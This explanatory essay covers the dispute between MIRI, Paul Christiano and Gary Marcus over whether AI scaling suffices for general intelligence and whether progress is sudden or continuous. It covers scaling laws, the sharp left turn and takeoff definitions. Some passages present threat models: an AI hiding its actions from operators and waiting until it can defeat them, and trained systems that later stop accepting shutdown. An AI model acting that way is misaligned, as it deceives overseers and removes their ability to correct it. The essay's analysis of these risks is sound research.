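# Does scaling AI produce a new kind of intelligence? The dispute between MIRI, Paul Christiano and Gary Marcus over sudden and continuous progress

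## Two separate questions about scaling

Scaling an AI system means improving it by giving a largely unchanged method more parameters, data or computation. Researchers disagree about how much scaling can achieve, and people often confuse two questions when they argue about it. The sufficiency question is whether scaling current methods is enough to reach general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across domains, including unfamiliar ones. The shape question is whether AI's capabilities, and their effects on the world, will rise smoothly or jump.

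Knowing whether today's methods can reach general intelligence would not settle whether progress will be sudden. Someone can think that today's methods will reach general intelligence and that the last stretch will be abrupt. Someone else can think that today's methods will stall and that researchers will have to find a new one, which will also improve year by year at a pace everybody can follow.

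### Who is arguing

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI works on the danger from AI systems far more capable than people, and its researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field. Yudkowsky expects AI's decisive rise in capability to come suddenly.

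The shape question, as these people argue it, goes back to a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights could let one small project build an AI that improves itself and could then overtake the rest of the world very quickly. Hanson replied that ability comes from many small tools and pieces of knowledge. Teams would copy and trade these, so no single project would pull far ahead, and even very fast growth would spread across the whole economy. Neither was discussing anything like today's language models, so the shape question is older than the methods people now ask the sufficiency question about.

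Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on getting language models to do what their developers intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He and Yudkowsky argued at length in the autumn of 2021, in chats that MIRI published. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano defends a "soft takeoff" (takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). On this view, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology, and the remaining progress would come from steady scaling over the coming decades. MIRI is Yudkowsky's institute, and its wording may be blunter than Christiano would choose.

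Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who studied how children learn language and later founded a machine-learning company. Since the late 1990s he has argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. He wants systems that combine these networks with explicit symbols and rules.

These three do not form two camps. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a podcast discussion with Yudkowsky and Marcus about whether AI could go catastrophically wrong. He sometimes sided with Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes with Yudkowsky against Marcus.

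### What a larger model has more of

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs. *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, uses the example of recognizing handwritten digits. Ten units, one for each digit, receive the same image, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest sum. In a deep network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

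The adjustable numbers are called parameters. If the image has 28 by 28 pixels, the ten-unit layer has 7,840 parameters, one for each pairing of a pixel with a unit. GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Training sets the parameters. A program feeds the network examples, measures its error and adjusts every parameter to reduce that error. For a language model, the examples are passages of text split into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and the task is to predict the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule for estimating it. Processing a token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations, for a total of roughly six per parameter per token. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³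 operations, so by that rule it processed about 300 billion tokens.

"Stack more layers" is a joking name for scaling. The wording goes back at least to December 2015, when He, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, "Is learning better networks as easy as stacking more layers?" At first, adding layers made their networks worse. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of the test images wrong, while an 18-layer network got 27.94% wrong. The deeper network also did worse on its own training examples, so the problem was not that it had memorised them too closely. The team then added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so the layers in between only had to learn a correction. The shortcuts added no parameters, and the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. With shortcuts in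 place, adding layers reduced the error, and the team went up to 152 layers.

By 2020 the phrase was a taunt aimed at people who thought AI needed something cleverer. *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), an essay about GPT-3, captions a picture of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with "just stack moar layers lol!" By late 2021 Yudkowsky was capitalizing the phrase.

Taken literally, the slogan is wrong about scaling. Kaplan and colleagues found that the number of layers hardly matters when the total number of parameters stays the same. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the error of a narrower one with 48. The sufficiency question is also ambiguous, because the shortcuts could count either as part of "stacking more layers" or as a discovery that stacking needed. Someone who counts every such repair as part of the present method will much more easily conclude that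 the present method suffices.

### What a scaling law states

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. For language models the error is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on text from web pages to which Reddit users had linked. Where neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, they found

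$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. This is a power law, and on a graph with logarithmic axes it is a straight line. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Take a model with a loss of 3.0, which typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. A model twice the size has a loss of about 2.85, or roughly 1 in 17. That is a small gain for twice the size, and by the same formula, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

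The regularity of the improvement impressed people. *A blitz through classical statistical learning theory* (2021), a set of lecture notes, contrasts deep learning, which keeps improving with more data and computation, with older methods, which often reach a point where more of either hardly helps. The blogger Scott Alexander adds in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that for about ten years everyone had expected adding layers to stop working, but it never had. This is a good reason to expect larger models to be better, but a weaker reason to expect them to be generally intelligent, because models can improve for a long time and still level off before they reach that point.

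The curves have limits. The loss cannot fall below zero, so Kaplan and colleagues expected the line to flatten eventually. They also found diminishing returns when only one input grows. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid them. Several later teams got a better fit by adding a constant to the formula, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. In that version, the loss approaches the constant as the model grows but never falls below it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, since different experiments give different slopes. Nobody has proved that the law must hold at every size.

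### From inputs to impact

Even a perfect scaling law would leave both questions open, because it predicts only loss. Between a larger training run and a changed world there is a chain with four links:

- the inputs, which are parameters, data and compute;
- the mechanism, meaning what the trained network does internally to arrive at its answers;
- the capability, meaning which tasks it can do and how well;
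- the impact on the economy, on science and on who holds power.

A discontinuity is a rise far larger than the earlier trend predicts, and it can occur at any link after the first. Branwen, an enthusiast for scaling, describes how the mechanism might change abruptly. A small network may store sums one by one, as in a table. As examples accumulate, the table grows too large, and at some point a general procedure for addition can predict the text using less of the network's capacity. The network then calculates sums instead of looking them up, even though its training data grew steadily.

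Capability need not follow loss in any obvious way either. Branwen concedes that GPT-3's raw scores on the standard tests would not have led a reader to expect what it could write. A sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, accepts that the loss will keep falling but denies that the next models will be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. So two people can agree about every point on the loss curve and still disagree about what it implies for capability.

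The last link is the easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a program reads invoices and gets 1.6% of them wrong, and its error rate halves every year. The firm has a clerk check every invoice until the error rate reaches 0.1%, and checking an invoice takes as long as processing it by hand. For the first three years, as the rate falls to 0.8%, 0.4% and then 0.2%, the firm saves no time. In the fourth year the rate reaches 0.1%, and the firm saves all of the clerk's time at once. Impact jumps even though capability improves smoothly. Across thousands of firms with different tolerances for error, however, the jumps would come at different times, and the total impact might look smooth.

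Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky argued about this link in late 2021. Yudkowsky held that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions, and that people imagine one smooth curve for AI only because they do not yet know the details. Ngo replied that humans will fill in whatever AI cannot do at each stage, which should smooth the impact even where capability is uneven. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said something like this was why he expected little effect on economic output until AI could bypass the human economy entirely. From much the same observation about human labour, Ngo concluded that AI's impact would grow gradually, while Yudkowsky concluded that it would stay small for a long time and then rise abruptly. A lack of economic impact is therefore weak evidence for either view over the other, at least early on.

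### The positions

Researchers who do "empirical machine learning" train a model, measure it, fit a curve, and trust the curve over an argument from first principles. Christiano's view has considerable support among them. One of them is Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the scaling-law paper and later became head of Anthropic. Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's view, because Amodei had more or less predicted it.

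But the method does not commit anyone to an answer. Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, denies that language models that produce text token by token are the way to superhuman intelligence (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wondered on the Dwarkesh Podcast why a model that is superhuman at coding competitions does not become a more tasteful programmer in general, and whether adding more training environments is the right response. On the shape question, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, expects general intelligence to blend into two and a half centuries of roughly 2% economic growth, according to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He forecasts a very smooth impact while stressing the defects of current models.

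| | Is scaling present methods enough? | Smooth or sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and MIRI | Doubtful; expects that something more is needed | Sudden, in capability and in impact |
| Christiano | Largely yes, in MIRI's summary of him | Smooth, in capability and in impact |
| Marcus | No | His case does not depend on an answer |

Yudkowsky thought it "doubtful" that more layers would suffice, but his statements from this period do not go as far as saying they *never* will. In his exchange with Ngo he said that GPT-3 had not convinced him that one could "straightforwardly extend the GPT architecture" to 300 trillion parameters and get human-equivalent performance. He thought it plausible that researchers would invent better architectures before it became practical to scale the old ones that far. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports his private remark that some later GPT plus "a few other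 things" could be dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence, which would still give scaling a large role.

He also told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to build general intelligence by means other than scaling, but he would not describe them. He said that publishing such a theory does the world a disservice if the theory is true, and that an argument resting on it is unsound if the theory is false. His critics have therefore been able to respond only to the part of his view that he was willing to write down.

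## The MIRI case that general intelligence arrives in a jump

Yudkowsky's written argument starts from a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Much of it comes from chats in the autumn of 2021. In the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he asks readers to report his remarks as what he sketched in a conversation on a given date, not as his "main scenario". He and his colleagues have since revised some of what he said then.

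### From handaxes to nuclear plants

Yudkowsky made the argument in September 2021, in a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The commentary opens the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, restated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* Put together, the two versions run like this:

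1. Human and chimpanzee brains share a design. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra "engineering" module. Some of the wiring differs and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger.
2. The genetic change was small. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so whatever separates the two species must fit into a modest number of additions to an ape.
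3. The difference in what the two species can do is enormous. Humans build nuclear plants and have been to the Moon.
4. Natural selection never favoured those abilities. It favoured ancestors who could chip flint handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another. The same brains later coped with nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, with no new hardware.
5. So, among the possible designs for a mind, there is a region where a small change brings ability in a great many fields at once. AI developers are searching among possible designs too, and they may run into it.

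Yudkowsky said our ancestors ran into "a core of overlapping somethingness", usually called the core of generality. The term refers to a mechanism that makes any mind that has it broadly capable.

The argument allows for gradual change in the brain and places the jump in capability and impact. Yudkowsky and Soares say that our ancestors' brains grew slightly bigger and better at each step. They compare this to a nuclear pile, where adding a little more uranium tips the reaction from dying out to running away. They illustrate the jump by saying that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to travel the rest of the way.

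Most people in this debate accept the first four steps in some form. The fifth is harder to establish because it rests on a single species. That case shows that the region exists for evolved brains, but not that the methods AI developers now use lead there, or that they would arrive as abruptly. Yudkowsky partly granted this in 2021, when he said there might be a different "cognitive technology" that gains breadth more gradually, and that current training methods go a bit further in that direction than evolution did.

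Comparing humans with chimpanzees also makes the jump look larger than it was. Chimpanzees are our cousins, and modern humans descend from a series of now-extinct species spread over some six million years. *Homo erectus* made handaxes and settled much of Africa and Asia. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that *Homo erectus* did not get partway to the Moon either. But how sudden the change looks depends largely on whether one measures it by moon landings or by, say, the range of places a species can live.

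### A precursor with 95% of the technology

In his essay, Christiano expected that before any AI had an overwhelming impact, a slightly worse one would have a large impact. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system could have 19 of the 20 insights a later one needs without having 95% of its ability or even 10% of its impact. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the impact. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that lacked one of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He also said that DeepMind's AlphaGo contained little that was new but still broke the trend in computer Go.

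He also thought that the environment can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in behaviour. An AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of the meaning of what it does would wait, because they would catch it. An AI that can hide everything would have no reason to wait. A difference of five percentage points in one skill would therefore separate an AI that shows no sign of danger from one that causes a catastrophe.

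Yudkowsky offered these only as possible cases in which the precursor exists without the smooth impact, and they are enough to show that the inference is invalid. They do not show that a jump is likely, and some are poor examples because they depend on how markets work and are little evidence about technology. Shoppers go where the sellers are, and people hold the currency that others will accept, so the leader in such a market takes most of it even when a rival is nearly as good. Yudkowsky also said he had trouble thinking of a clear case where a near-complete precursor did have a sizeable impact. The steam engine looks like one, since Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines for half a century before Watt improved on them.

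### Shallow and deep generality

By 2021 GPT-3 could already do many things, so Yudkowsky had to explain why it was not the general intelligence he had in mind. He said it had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality".

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky told Christiano that it memorizes shallow patterns far faster than evolution accumulates genes. Given a huge dataset, he argued, it can therefore cover a wide field without the depth an animal needs to cope with its world. He put GPT-3 in the same class as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games. Both beat chimpanzees at a wide variety of tasks, but he thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee.

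Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on what depth would look like, and their exchange shows how hard it is to turn the distinction into a test. Ngo proposed comparing GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky said that such a person was far above GPT-3, and when Ngo asked for something the person could do and GPT-3 could not, he suggested inventing a handaxe without ever having seen one. Ngo doubted that people at the 10th percentile invent handaxes. He then proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month, asking them and GPT-3 about inflation and prices, and seeing who answered better. Yudkowsky would not guess how many people would beat GPT-3. He objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, and that for a fair match the person should read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them.

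He also described in advance several achievements that other people might find impressive but that would not count against his view. A later GPT might debate a professor of economics and hold a reasonable position, he said, and still be unable to do science, as long as its points already existed somewhere on the internet. In a comment of 25 September 2021, in Ngo and Yudkowsky, he was "pretty fine" with the possibility of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the world ends, but not with the possibility of one designing working nanomachinery before then.

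He did make a loose prediction. He told Ngo it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time alongside AIs that converse like people and could run their own companies but are not much good at science, though he did not put a number on "a long time".

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* describes a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to general intelligence, rather than two kinds of generality. Ngo argues that a network that has to store more and more patterns must start to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, the network gradually builds a model of that world. Branwen's example of a table of sums turning into a procedure for addition shows the same process in a single task. Ngo admitted that he deserved less credit for the idea because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared. Still, the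 idea explains why training on text alone had worked so well, and Yudkowsky offered no way to measure the difference between depth and a very large stock of shallow patterns.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares named the expected jump the "sharp left turn", which became its usual name. He writes in *A central AI alignment problem* that at some point an AI will start to work really well in fields far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would need no explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for good rocket engineers.

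Soares cares about this because of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. He expects the AI's abilities to carry over to the new fields without its good behaviour. He imagines a company, "OpenMind", that trains its systems to accept being switched off, to leave their surroundings alone and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the systems are still capable but no longer accept being switched off. His model is again human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but once the apes were clever enough to understand this, they invented contraception to avoid having children.

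He also argues, without relying on chimpanzees, that very different training tasks all teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. A simple logical structure underlies these tasks, just as arithmetic underlies every case of sharing out apples. Many kinds of training therefore lead to good thinking, but they leave the AI's goal open, and nothing similar draws that goal towards what humans want. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities.

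Soares says he is not talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to produce the next. He says that this process could cause a left turn, but that humans pulled away from the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

The image of a well explains where a system ends up, but not why the last part of the descent should be quick. For that, Soares turns to the history of life. When critics tell him that somebody else would have a slightly worse AI first, he answers that humans put a sharp kink in the curves for animal airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He then lists the critics' likely replies, which are the ones that matter most: natural selection was not optimizing very intelligently, humans were not so far above the trend, or culture caused the change. He says he will not argue further in that essay.

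He admitted that little could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He could not specify those thresholds but hoped he would recognise them. He called it "inconvenient" that sceptics of his view were liable to stay sceptical until it was too late.

### Ruthenis and the binary view

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, went further than Soares on both the shape and sufficiency questions. His 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rests on the belief that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between", and that scaling up language models will not produce it. Ruthenis thinks a belief of this kind separates Yudkowsky and Soares from most AI researchers, but he adds that the essay does not represent their views and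 that they disagree with some of his framing.

Ruthenis argues by analogy with computers. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out every possible computation, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of this will be unable to do some computations, however much time and memory it has. He believes human thought has a similar property, in that people can think about any structure, however unfamiliar, bundle its parts into something simpler (many traders become "the market") and plan with the result. He expects every capable agent to need this ability, because the world is too large for any mind to represent in full.

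Ruthenis then explains how a language model can seem generally intelligent without being so. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, although the word almost certainly never appeared in its training data. Ruthenis supposes that the model has a routine for arithmetic with a blank for the variable's name, which it fills in. He supposes that it also has more abstract routines above this one, first for solving equations, then for mathematical reasoning, and so on. In his view, the model can adapt only in ways that training has already prepared, and it cannot make a new routine for itself. He concedes that enough such routines would in the limit amount to full general intelligence, but he expects this approach to be "ruinously inefficient".

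The first commenter under the essay pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Turing-completeness is a very low bar, and some extremely simple systems clear it. If general intelligence is similar, AI may have cleared the bar long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995, and all progress since has been a matter of degree. A home computer from the 1980s and a modern supercomputer are both Turing-complete, and they differ almost entirely in speed and memory. The commenter also noted that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art had each once seemed to require a general core, but that engineers had built systems that handled them all without one.

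Ruthenis answered that if there were no threshold, animals should often succeed by means that people cannot understand. For example, an octopus would do something clever and we would never work out why it helped. In fact, we always seem able to work it out. This is some reason to think that humans are past a threshold, but we cannot tell from it which side a language model is on.

The essay distinguishes a jump in mechanism from a jump in capability. A core of generality might form inside a network but at first use little of its computation, while older routines override most of what it does. From outside, the system would look much as before. *Homo sapiens* had brains of modern size for thousands of years before civilization. So the mechanism could jump before the capability does, which in principle leaves time to study a weak general intelligence.

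Ruthenis doubts that anyone would get that time, because he suspects an overhang, meaning resources already in place that a new method could use at once. Today's models have an immense stock of routines and a great deal of computation. A core that formed inside one of them would have all of this available, so the two jumps might come within a few steps of each other in a single training run. He also doubts that anyone would notice the first jump. A model that masters a new board game may only be combining what it learned from two old ones, and a model that could found a new science would already be too dangerous to test. The remaining option is to inspect the network directly, but he thought the tools for that did not yet exist.

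### Three replies to the chimpanzee argument

Christiano replies that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at living as chimpanzees and did not reward general usefulness. Because AI developers reward usefulness at every step, he expects them to find a weak form of generality early and improve it from there, whereas generality evolved late, in an animal whose brain was already highly developed.

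Yudkowsky accepted much of this in his exchange with Christiano. He said the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim at generality, and that it was "very plausibly true" that the first general systems would be weaker than humans. But he denied that Christiano's conclusion followed. It required a technology broad enough to double the world economy in four years, but too narrow to reach superhuman intelligence in that time even with a hundred times the computation. Yudkowsky thought nothing in Christiano's reply showed that such a technology exists. In his view, Christiano was dismissing the one known case because circumstances differ, then going back to assuming smooth progress.

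Both have a point, which leaves the question more open than either wanted. If the only known case arose under different pressures, it is weak evidence for a jump. But discounting it is not evidence for a smooth rise. That evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of how technologies usually improve.

Ngo gave a different reply, based on culture. He told Yudkowsky that he had once found the argument fairly compelling but came to doubt it after looking into the details. He argued that humans advanced quickly partly because they began to pass knowledge on, whereas AI systems learn from human knowledge from the start. He thought humans' rise would also have been more gradual if they had had another intelligent species to learn from early on. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages humans lacked, since brains cannot merge or grow at will, while with AI one could "just run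 more and more of it". Ngo objected that it was hard to make a trained network use more computation while answering a question. That objection was fair in 2021 but is much weaker now, because models produce long chains of reasoning, then review and extend them, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement.

More broadly, Yudkowsky counted culture as one of the thresholds that he expected any complicated history to contain, AI's included.

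Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) gives the most detailed version of the culture reply. Pope roughly estimates that a brain makes 1.2 billion updates for each one evolution makes, assuming two brain updates a second and 20-year generations. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If human culture saves even one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as genes can change. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly all along, and the explosion came when culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost.

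Pope sees no such leak in AI development. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. Some researchers have tried nested schemes, in which an outer process tunes an inner learner, but these come nowhere near evolution's billionfold imbalance between the two. In one scheme, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of it. Pope argues that we know why human abilities jumped and that the cause is absent from AI, so forecasters should stop citing evolution altogether.

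*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since the mechanism is rarely exactly the same in a new case. That seems hasty, because a fire caused by petrol stored next to a stove is little evidence about the fire risk in a house with no petrol. A stronger objection to Pope is that culture may not be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, including how to use tools, but their knowledge hardly accumulates. Something about human brains made the difference, and if it was small, then a small change did make an enormous gain possible, much as Yudkowsky says.

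AI also loses some of what it learns, though far less than evolution did. A model that works something out in one conversation normally begins the next without it, much as an animal's learning dies with it, but most of what a model knows comes from training, and every copy shares it. Soares left the culture reply unanswered in 2022. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some of both "from the get-go". They suggest that AI is missing other things, including long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, which is surprisingly close to Pope's own account of lost learning. Pope allows for a fast takeoff through AIs that gather their own training data or help with AI research. He expects it to be less abrupt than the human one and thinks people could experiment with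 it along the way.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Yudkowsky and his colleagues have become less sure about the sufficiency question. In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that more layers would suffice, and told Christiano that systems like GPT-3 were "lacking some deep aspects of architecture". He also remarked that many abilities had seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which he took as a point in favour of jumps. In 2022, Soares mentioned language models mainly to say what people could not conclude from them. He thought a model's ability to answer moral questions as well as other questions was not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

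By the summer of 2025 he and Yudkowsky had to describe systems that hundreds of millions of people used. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), also in the supplement, they answer that you could call it that if you like. They guess that GPT-5 is still less general at reasoning than a human child. As in 2021, they explain that the model uses a vast stock of "shallower patterns" where the child uses "deeper mental gears". A little more scale might close the gap, but if the design is too shallow, it might take one new algorithm, or four. "Nobody knows", they write. They also say it isn't clear whether language models can go all the way to superintelligence. They discuss these models because this is the approach that currently works, but their warning is about superintelligence however anyone builds it.

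This is a sensible position to hold in public, but it makes the core of generality harder to pin down. The supplement also contains some evidence against the simplest version of the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility that if a brain three or four times larger made the difference between chimpanzees and humans, a model three or four times larger might do the same for AI. In a note, they also reckon that models grew a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is about five quadruplings, and by their own account none of them took AI past the threshold. Parameters are not neurons, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

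### Does the 2025 book still need a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone does not depend on a jump. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us, and that it hardly matters whether this happens quickly or slowly. They still consider a very fast rise "decently likely", and think people should act early because there may be little time between the first obvious warning and human extinction.

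Clara Collier disagrees in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk* (September 2025). She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it, although much of the rest depends on it, including the fictional takeover in the middle chapters and the claim that humanity gets only "one shot at the real test". If AI improves continuously, Collier argues, researchers can learn from systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones and have many chances to get it right. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there. (He had conceded to Ngo in 2021 that the gap was "a little broader" than he used to think.) Yudkowsky told her, in response to an earlier version of the review, that his arguments do not depend on fast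 takeoff, but she was not persuaded that he could be so certain of doom without "some radical discontinuity".

They are partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky is right that even if AI improves gradually, there is a first moment when a system could defeat its makers if it tried, and no earlier test quite reproduces that situation. His example of the AI that hides 95% of its actions and waits is a discontinuity in impact, which could happen even if capability rises slowly. So the claim that superintelligence could be fatal does not by itself require a jump in capability.

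The book's title makes a stronger claim, however. To be nearly certain that every attempt at alignment will fail, one has to believe that what researchers learn from weaker systems will be of little use with stronger ones. A sharp left turn would explain why those lessons don't carry over. Without it, researchers might spend years working with systems just short of the dangerous level, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need another reason to think researchers would learn almost nothing in that time.

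## The case that capabilities rise continuously

Paul Christiano thinks researchers will get some of that time. He explained why in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay on which Yudkowsky later wrote a running commentary. Christiano expects this period to last years and to be chaotic.

### What counts as slow

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If output doubles in n years at a steady annual rate g, then

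$$(1+g)^n = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = 2^{1/n} - 1$$

Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means growing 100%. At 3% a year, the starting point in Christiano's essay, doubling takes about 23 years.

The word "complete" rules out a four-year doubling that depends on a one-year doubling within it. If output grows by 3% a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth, it more than doubles over the four years, but only because of the final year, so this takeoff is fast. If output instead grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and then 40%, it more than doubles before growth in any single year comes near 100%, and the takeoff is slow.

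Even the slow version would be about six times as fast as growth today. Christiano also expects growth to keep accelerating. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the four-year doubling and all later ones would fit into eight years, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on never exceeds 8. Something would presumably stop the series, but there would be little time for gradual adjustment. AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, contrasts Christiano's definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older one, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one months or years. Most of what Christiano calls slow is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

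AI Impacts also looked for past cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. One period it singles out is 10,000 to 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading. Christiano has likened a takeoff too fast to fit his definition to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

Christiano's view implies that AI will have large effects before superintelligence exists. He pictures people making decisions about very powerful AI in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. He thought his opponents pictured a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Christiano's summary was that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky calls that phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the effects may come later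 too. He is right about that, but Christiano's claim holds for a fixed date of superintelligence, since a slower takeoff then means that more happens before that date.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year and everyone then to die within seconds. He was happy to argue that the economy would not double over a four-year period before that happened.

Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls the definition "obviously arbitrary" and complains that people tacitly add other assumptions to it, such as that a slow takeoff will alert the public or make alignment much easier. Even an arbitrary threshold can make a claim checkable, and this one does. His second objection seems better founded, since the definition doesn't mention what the public notices.

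Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a 1 in 3 chance. Christiano puts the probability of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes at 10 to 20%.

### Why investment should make progress smooth

The argument starts from the modest claim that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky thinks this can be true and irrelevant. His example is the nuclear pile in which physicists in Chicago first sustained a chain reaction, in 1942. He says an almost critical pile existed one hour earlier.

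So Christiano's argument requires the slightly worse AI to be useful and to come well before the better one. He argues that the pursuit of profit would bring about both. An AI with most of the abilities of a superintelligence would be worth a fortune. If somebody can raise X dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, since its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, back to products that are only mildly useful. At each stage the profits attract competitors. When many well-funded teams work on the same technology, they soon find the easy gains, and after that it improves in small steps.

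Christiano's argument depends on the claim about small steps. Everyone agrees that some precursor will exist, but Christiano has to show that it will be nearly as useful as its successor. A precursor could share most of its successor's parts and still be much less useful, as in all of Yudkowsky's counterexamples, such as a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights. But if many competitors have been trying to improve usefulness itself, the best of them is much less likely to still be far behind the day before the breakthrough.

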